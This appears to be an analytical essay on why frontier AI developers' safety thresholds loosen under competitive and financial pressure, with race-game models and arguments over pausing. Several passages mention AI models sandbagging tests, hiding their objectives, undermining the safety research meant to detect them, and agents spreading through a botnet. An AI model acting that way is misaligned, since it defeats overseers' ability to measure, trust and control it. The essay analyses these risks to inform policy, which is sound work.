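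The safety argument for secrecy is partly convincing. If Anthropic published the methods that had sped up its research, its competitors could use them too, and the whole industry would have less time to prepare. But Anthropic also declined to give the committee the unredacted report, and the argument is weaker for withholding information from a small group of officials who could read it in confidence. Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason was behind any particular one.

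METR's independence gives its conclusions some weight even without the evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for its analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

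Anthropic also limited the investigation by dropping one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Without that check, the published findings do not show whether safety work was getting a larger or smaller share as progress sped up.

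## Why do safety thresholds loosen under pressure?

A safety threshold puts little burden on a company until one of its models reaches it. To keep the rule after that, the company has to hold back a product while rivals go on working and it still has to pay for computing. Test results are often unclear, and the company can rewrite the rule. All of this pushes toward looser thresholds. Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, and there is some evidence for that, mostly in testing and disclosure.

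### How a race wears down safety

Teams that all fear a disaster can still make one likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. The larger it is, the less a team can gain by cutting safety.
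- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose two teams, both with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, don't know their own capability or each other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth *s*, here 1, because a team with full enmity gets nothing from a rival's success, so the team gains about 0.01. It loses only about 0.005, because its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The net gain is about 0.005,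 which gives both teams a reason to lower their safety.

As both teams keep cutting, a win becomes worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. Further cuts stop helping a team once 0.01 × *s* falls to 0.005, which happens at *s* = 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained an advantage, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases, all with *µ* = 1.

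| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More rivals usually raise the risk, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes the winner more likely to be capable enough to win while being careful. Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk.

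More surprisingly, information can weaken safety, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a strong reason to take less care. In the two-team case where each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had volunteers play a two-player race in which risky moves were faster but built up danger for the player who made them, and found that falling behind drove players to take risks.

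Later models qualify the earlier result on information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states which can see each other's capabilities usually run less risk than states that know only their own, because some discover that the gap between them is too wide for racing to be worthwhile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed over time while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Frontier developers are closer to this situation, and might hold back if they could see a rival's advance in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. By that logic, an accident can slow a race by making the danger look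 larger, as the break-in at Hugging Face slowed OpenAI.

A developer also has to divide limited staff and computing power between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

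*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative numbers, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve all three companies, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The companies go faster than this rule would allow because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then adjusted the strength of competition until the modeled companies chose that speed. The model therefore shows how strongly companies would have to be competing to move that fast, but it is not evidence that they are competing that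 strongly.

Safety frameworks fit these models, although none of the models is explicitly about them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written into their rules that their actions may depend on what their rivals do, and Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its pause rule.

### What a delay costs

Frontier developers plan to buy far more computing power than their current sales could pay for. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion in computing commitments. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time.

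OpenAI is in a weaker position. It took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and lost more than that, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). It told investors in February to expect about $600 billion in computing costs and raised the figure to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

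| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $10.1 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million | Loss of more than $10.9 billion |
| Computing power | $895.4 billion committed | $856 billion planned |

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving any launch, boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including which computing bills would continue and how cash, forecasts and executive pay would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's growth as 45% in three months, which allows a rough estimate. If all of that growth came from new models and a 90-day delay removed three months of it, Anthropic would take in $17.0 billion the next quarter instead of about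 $24.7 billion. The $7.7 billion loss is probably too high, because existing models would keep winning customers, but it could be too low if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

Anthropic could afford that, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. OpenAI has less room. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That is about $11 billion every 90 days, not counting any loss from a delay.

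Outside shareholders can't make Anthropic move faster by vote alone. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance their financial interests against the public benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But investors can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

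Anthropic's business plan also conflicts with one of its thresholds. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The same ability triggers Anthropic's remaining promises to delay.

It is harder to show that money has loosened a rule. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause, and Morningstar puts its value at $965 billion in its latest funding round before the filing. The stakes rose, but the models also became more capable and the number of serious rivals grew, so the timing alone is not enough to identify the cause. Developers have also held back despite financial pressure. OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer of 2026 while losing more than $10 billion a quarter, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay in the month it had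 planned to go public.

### Tests that allow the convenient answer

If a safety threshold is vague or the test for it is unreliable, a company that wants to go ahead can say it hasn't crossed the threshold without lying. With a precise threshold and a reliable test, it would have to break its rule openly. For instance, METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic fell on both sides of the company's twofold threshold, so Anthropic could have defended saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

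Suppose a model sits exactly at a threshold, and its developer has five sound ways to measure it, each with an independent 50% chance of putting it below the threshold. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, so a developer that chooses its method after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. If it chooses beforehand, the chance of a result below the threshold is only 50%. This is why it matters that OpenAI sets its warning scores in advance, and why a threshold that needs a new judgment each time is easier to loosen.

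Ambiguity can work against the company's plans, as it did with both Claude Opus 4 and Astra, where it led to more caution. Its effect depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so an unclear result called for more protection.

But that burden grows as tests get weaker, because the company has to protect more models that may not need protection. Unclear results made Anthropic more careful in 2025, but they helped justify a looser rule in the 2026 rewrite.

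OpenAI's framework shows another way that poor measurement can weaken a rule. Since April 2025, OpenAI has set thresholds only for dangers that are measurable and meet certain other criteria. It puts dangers it can't yet test well into a separate group for research. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that this group includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It is reasonable not to set a threshold that no one can check, but a model that sandbags could also hide the abilities for which OpenAI does have thresholds. The reliability of those thresholds therefore depends on research into sandbagging, which has no deadline.

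Anthropic's models have become better at hiding their objectives and behavior, and the company warned investors that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models also do an increasing share of the company's safety research, so a badly aligned model could interfere with the work meant to detect it.

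### Shorter tests and missing reports in 2024 and 2025

Faster releases had already put pressure on testing. In 2024 some OpenAI employees complained that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. By April 2025 there were reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance," according to The Decoder.

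Heidecke's answer is convincing for automated tests, but less so for laboratory studies or testing by outside experts who need time to learn how a new model behaves. The shorter schedule therefore favored automated tests, which were already the easiest for a model to pass or fail for the wrong reasons.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests, about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been accurate, but each company decided for itself when a report was required.

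Safety practices are now more regular. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, in addition to its Risk Reports, and it has a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI now requires safety reviews before more employees can use a model and before release. But testing time can still be short, as it was before OpenAI slowed work on Astra.

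### When the company can rewrite the rule

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, according to the policy's changelog. By a rough count, six revisions loosened something and five tightened something, with several doing both, so the count alone doesn't show a consistent trend.

Anthropic's changes look more one-sided when sorted by what the rules do. It mostly weakened the rules that could make it wait, the last of which was the general duty to pause, and strengthened the rules that make it explain itself, such as those on Risk Reports and outside review. The main exceptions are the thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025, which brought more models under the pause rule while it was in force.

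Other developers' revisions look similar. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both mostly loosened their rules on halting development, but added protections or reviews for models used internally.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that the pause clause was the only part of the 2023 policy that really bound the company. The later rules on approval and outside review add some checks, but they don't replace the pause clause.

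Rules that require developers to wait loosen because staff discover the inconvenience when a rule is about to apply. That is when someone has a reason to propose a change. No one faces similar pressure to strengthen a rule when their models are far from its threshold. The people who would have to announce the delay also help decide whether to change the rule. Reporting rules are less of a burden and please regulators and customers, so developers have less reason to loosen them. An accident can reverse the pressure, as when OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework after the break-in at Hugging Face.

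The companies would say they were learning, and some changes, such as the end of OpenAI's double scoring, do look like corrections. Timing can roughly distinguish learning from pressure, because a company can learn at any time but pressure is greatest just before a rule applies. By that test, Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025 and its rewrite of February 2026 look like responses to pressure, since each came when a rule applied or seemed about to. However, OpenAI left its Critical rule in place when Astra reached it. These examples suggest that pressure affects some amendments, but there are too few to estimate how many.

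### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer, an idea he calls the "Race to the Top." In such a race, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and publishes its methods. Recruits, customers and the press reward it, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

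Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a practice it is known for, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He does not name a practice or a company in that account, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

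The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence, because outsiders can check the dates. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's. More recently, Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

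But weaker rules may spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for reckless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, or that companies copied one another when they adopted the original frameworks. The practices that have spread most clearly are relatively easy to adopt, such as publishing a policy or admitting evaluators. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

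There is less evidence that customers reward restraint. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it formed closer ties with large companies that wanted to use the model for defense, according to Fortune (2026). Its annual revenue rate rose by an estimated 58% in March, before the announcement, so the restriction cannot have caused that growth. The partners also got early access to an unusually capable model, which they might have wanted regardless of why Anthropic restricted it. Customers certainly respond to quality. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to its disappointing models and a strong one from OpenAI.

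Amodei concedes that a race to the bottom is "very real," and that his strategy of staying in the lead speeds up the whole field, even as it gives a company more influence over its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor tradeoff if the standard at the "top" is still too low, especially since Amodei says a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

The economic models differ on how far one company's example can slow the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's, rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the market divides the prize. OpenAI's partial pause in the summer of 2026 was a small real-world test. It lasted only weeks, and OpenAI had made no lasting commitment that a rival could respond to. Anthropic was not slowing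 its development broadly that August, and its own delay came only in November.

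## Should safety come first when it conflicts with progress?

Safety should usually come first when the delay would last weeks or months and the company is near the front. The case for delay weakens as the delay grows, because people lose benefits in the meantime and a less careful rival becomes more likely to get ahead. A slowdown lasting years would probably work only if other developers, including those in China, slowed down too.

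Much of the debate is about the danger of people losing control of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. Thresholds for weapons and hacking deal with nearer and smaller dangers, but a company that reaches one faces the same choice between waiting and going ahead.

### A catastrophe is permanent and a delay is not

The most basic argument for safety has three premises:

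1. A developer that goes ahead without adequate safeguards risks a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.
2. A developer that waits loses time and money, but it can go ahead later.
3. When one mistake is permanent and the other is not, people should risk the one they can recover from.

The developer should therefore wait until its safeguards are ready. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) makes this argument to people who accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but who still oppose doing so. He writes that, for cases where survival does require slowing down, they are in effect saying that "our plan is to die." Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

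The best argument against putting safety first is that some people will die during the delay. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, and a 90-day delay postponed it by exactly 90 days, about 15 million more people would die.

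Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the current 40, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%.

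But a safety threshold delays a launch rather than cancelling it, so the value of waiting depends on how much safer each year of delay makes the launch.

### What a year of waiting buys

Let *P* be the chance that launching a superintelligence today ends in disaster, and let *d* be how much a year of safety work would lower that chance. Let *h* be the yearly risk from other causes that a safe superintelligence would remove. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *P*. Waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − *h*) × (1 − *P* + *d*), because people must first survive the year. So waiting is better if *d* is more than about *h* × (1 − *P*).

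The table applies this formula with an invented *P* of 20%. The values of *h* come from Carlsmith and Bostrom.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk from other causes (*h*) | Fall in AI risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Human civilization | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| People alive now, based on how many die each year | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| People alive now, based on 40 remaining years of life | 2.5% | 2.1 percentage points |

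Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high and uses the other two figures. For a delay of a year or two, his 0.75% seems the better choice, because it counts the people who would die in that time. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects safety research to achieve that easily for some years, though maybe not for decades, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

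Bostrom's model favors launching as soon as possible when the starting risk is low, and waiting, typically for less than ten years, when the risk is higher. The longest waits come when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if there is almost none. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label "accelerationism" fits the low-risk cases better than the high-risk ones, where the model recommends far longer waits than any frontier developer has accepted.

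Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith calls ignoring them a "morally glaring omission." Counting them favors patience, as the first row of the table shows, because a catastrophe would deprive all of them of life, while a few years' delay would harm them very little.

A slowdown could have other drawbacks. Carlsmith warns that the world might become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build and defenses didn't keep up. Progress held back by the restriction could also accumulate and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.

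These calculations assume that everyone waits. If one company holds back one model, its older models stay in use and its rivals keep working, so the benefits are hardly delayed. The lives that might be lost in a general delay are therefore a weak argument against a single company's pause. The same fact limits how much the pause can improve safety.

### How much margin does uncertainty justify?

Tests cannot show exactly how close a model is to a threshold. Treating a dangerous model as safe usually does far more harm than treating a safe model as dangerous. Therefore, a developer should act before it is sure that the model has crossed it.

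How early a developer should hold back depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a safety threshold. Going ahead with a dangerous model would do harm *L*, and holding back a safe one would do harm *D*. The developer should wait if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*. If *L* is 50 times *D*, it should wait whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If *L* is only five times *D*, the figure rises to about 17%. Anthropic acted on this kind of reasoning with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with Astra.

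No safety margin, however, will satisfy someone who wants certainty. Carlsmith objects to advocates who would lift a restriction only after a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus, and to those who think restraint is worthwhile even when the risk is 1% or less, no matter how slowly safety work is reducing it. He argues that the decision must depend on what further delay would achieve, because other dangers continue in the meantime.

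For example, a developer that sees a 5% chance of serious danger has good reason to wait two months for better safeguards. If the safeguards are finished, the chance is still 5%, and no available test or research could lower it, waiting another two months would achieve nothing. The developer then has to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable, and should not go ahead if it isn't.

Carlsmith would prefer something like a responsible scaling policy to a single long pause. Developers would face restraints again at each new level of AI ability and have a realistic way to qualify for the next. He would also let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. That is sensible, but it creates the same loophole as OpenAI's clause on reckless rivals, because the developer that wants a lower standard may also judge how close those projects are.

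### Would developers use the time well?

Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 but now supports one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

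He argues that researchers learn how AI goes wrong by studying models that can go wrong in serious ways. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, or deceive people and attack computer systems to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so he concludes that extra time is now worth having. He believes that one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

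The same premise could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because if researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, they will probably learn even more from next year's. To answer this, Amodei has to claim that the danger is growing faster than what researchers can learn, and his fear about the botnet amounts to that claim.

In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for that plan. It happened during an internal test, so a pause just before deployment would have come too late to prevent it.

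Others think Amodei is asking for too little. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He and Amodei disagree about how quickly safety work reduces the risk (*d* in the formula above), and nobody has a good way to measure that rate.

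A company also might not spend the time on safety. Outsiders still don't know how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capability, because the company dropped METR's planned check.

### What a broken promise costs later

A company might expect to do little harm by breaking one safety promise on one occasion. The argument from trust is that it should keep the promise anyway:

1. Companies and governments can slow down together only if each expects the others to keep their word.
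2. They judge this partly by what the others did when an earlier promise became expensive.
3. A company that drops a promise under pressure gives them reason to expect the same again.

So breaking the promise also makes later agreements harder, a cost that the company may leave out of its calculation.

Trust alone can sustain an agreement only if each side would keep it when it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would, because each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if it won't.

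In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if the home country rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the home country has reason to rush too, since winning means a lower risk and a better outcome for itself. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

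Whether that extra risk is worth taking depends on how much the country wants to win. Suppose it values survival in a world it leads at 1 and survival in a shared world at *m*. Rushing past a patient rival is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. A country that sees a shared future as at least 60% as good as its own victory should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same.

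In a situation like this, both sides can end up rushing just because each expects the other to, and broken promises encourage that expectation. But Carlsmith adds that a government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever the others do, and trust would not change its mind.

A skeptic can reply that rivals rely on inspection more than on reputation. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program while it was a party. With good inspections, a past broken promise would matter less. But inspectors can find a large data center much more easily than a secret research project, so reputation would still matter. Williams and Freund's defense of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also has some merit, because openly withdrawing a promise probably damages trust less than secretly ignoring it, though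 the reaction on LessWrong showed that it still does some damage.

### When waiting lets a rival go first

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that one developer slowing down could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

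In a hypothetical case, a company that goes ahead now will arrive first, with a 4% risk of catastrophe. If it waits for better safeguards, its own risk falls to 2%, but a rival whose risk is 8% then has a chance *q* of arriving first. The total risk from waiting is (1 − *q*) × 2% + *q* × 8%, or 2% + 6% × *q*. Waiting is safer only if *q* is below one third. At a *q* of 10% the risk from waiting is 2.6%, and at 50% it is 5%.

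So the warning can be right, but it depends on the numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Waiting is safer if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| Waiting cuts the company's own risk only to 3% | 20% |
| The rival's risk is 20% | 11% |
| The rival's risk is 5% | 67% |
| The rival has a 25% chance of arriving first even if the company goes ahead | 50% |

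The length of the delay matters too, because *q* should be small while the company has a comfortable lead and rise as the lead runs out. Carlsmith calls using up this time "burning a lead." A company four months ahead can probably wait six weeks without much danger of a rival passing it, but not a year.

The example leaves out rivals that copy the leader. They may borrow its methods or hurry to match its releases, and in either case they will slow down if the leader does. Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so holding back should slow the field at least a little. If the rival also uses the time to cut its risk from 8% to 4%, waiting is safer at every *q* below 100%. Economic models of AI races differ on how strongly rivals would respond.

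It also assumes that only the first arrival matters. If both models eventually arrive and either could independently cause a catastrophe, going ahead leads to a combined risk of 1 − 0.96 × 0.92, or 11.7%, while waiting leads to 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or 9.8%. Waiting is then safer whatever *q* is. This assumption seems closer to the truth for biological weapons, since one company's safer model does not stop criminals from using another company's riskier one.

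Arriving first helps if the careful company can use its model to protect people from the careless one. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for this. His case is good in cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. A company that relies on this argument should be able to explain how its model will help defenders in the time it gains.

Finally, someone has to estimate the risks, and a company is likely to think well of its own precautions. If two companies each put their own risk at 4% and the other's at 8%, both can use the example to justify going ahead, although they can't both be right.

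### Influence and research at the frontier

Anthropic has another reason not to fall behind. Its researchers can best study the dangers of the most advanced models if they have such models, and governments, recruits and rivals give more attention to a leading company. The argument is that AI becomes less safe everywhere if a careful company loses both advantages by slowing down.

Carlsmith replies that a company that drops out of the race can still do safety research and publish it. It could probably put more of its staff and computing power into that work, though it would be studying older models. Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly the older models stop resembling the newest ones. When progress is rapid, that might take only months.

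The argument is much more convincing against leaving the race than against a short delay. A company that waits six weeks still has models close to the frontier, and Amodei himself says it can influence others without being in first place. The argument is also risky, because a company could cite its future influence every time a delay became expensive, and so never accept one.

Amodei says Anthropic has avoided this and has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than it appeared to have.

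### The question of China

A government could make all the companies in its country wait, but no authority could do the same to both the United States and China. Each country fears what the other would do with a lead.

President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," as he told reporters on September 13 (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but said winning would itself help with the risks.

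Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states if they slow down. In the worst case, those states might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this risk. The worry applies to both companies and countries, because a rule that slows only American developers would help Chinese ones catch up.

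Amodei would keep the American lead by slowing China as well. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the later essay, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI," as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

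A commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, calls the proposed slowdown a trap for China. It argues that if China joins a slowdown based on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards could become global rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If China refuses, others will accuse it of neglecting safety (Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力*, 2026).

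These critics have interests of their own, but they raise a real problem. In the stag hunt, a country holds back only if it values the shared outcome enough, and China has less reason to value an agreement that keeps it in second place. The chip controls that make a short American slowdown safer may therefore make a long joint one harder to negotiate. Dropping the controls would also be risky, because China could use the chips to catch up and then refuse to slow down.

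Even if China and the United States both wanted to pause, they would struggle to make an agreement last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, since fewer people would be working on them, but automated research could speed them up.

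Approving the next step would also be difficult. To judge whether a model is safe, inspectors need to know how it works, and each country would suspect the other's inspectors of passing on its methods. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large group of countries could control computing power well enough to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. He worries more about enforcement that relies on one dominant country, or that puts all advanced AI into one international project, because either would concentrate a lot of power.

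### Pace, pause or press on

Anthropic holds that developers should slow down but not stop. Amodei defines pacing as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models while training and technical progress continue. He wants outside evaluators working within each company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at a global agreement. Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

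Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment about safety. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to hold this view, since staying near the front makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

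The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. In Lifland's account, a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then try very hard to agree on a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

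Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right about how long this will take, Amodei's plan depends more on international agreement than he admits in his November essay. But the short lead is also a problem for Lifland. The United States would be using it up during the talks, and if China expected the pause to end within months, it could wait. The plan is strongest if American leaders can offer China something it wants more than the time it would gain by waiting.

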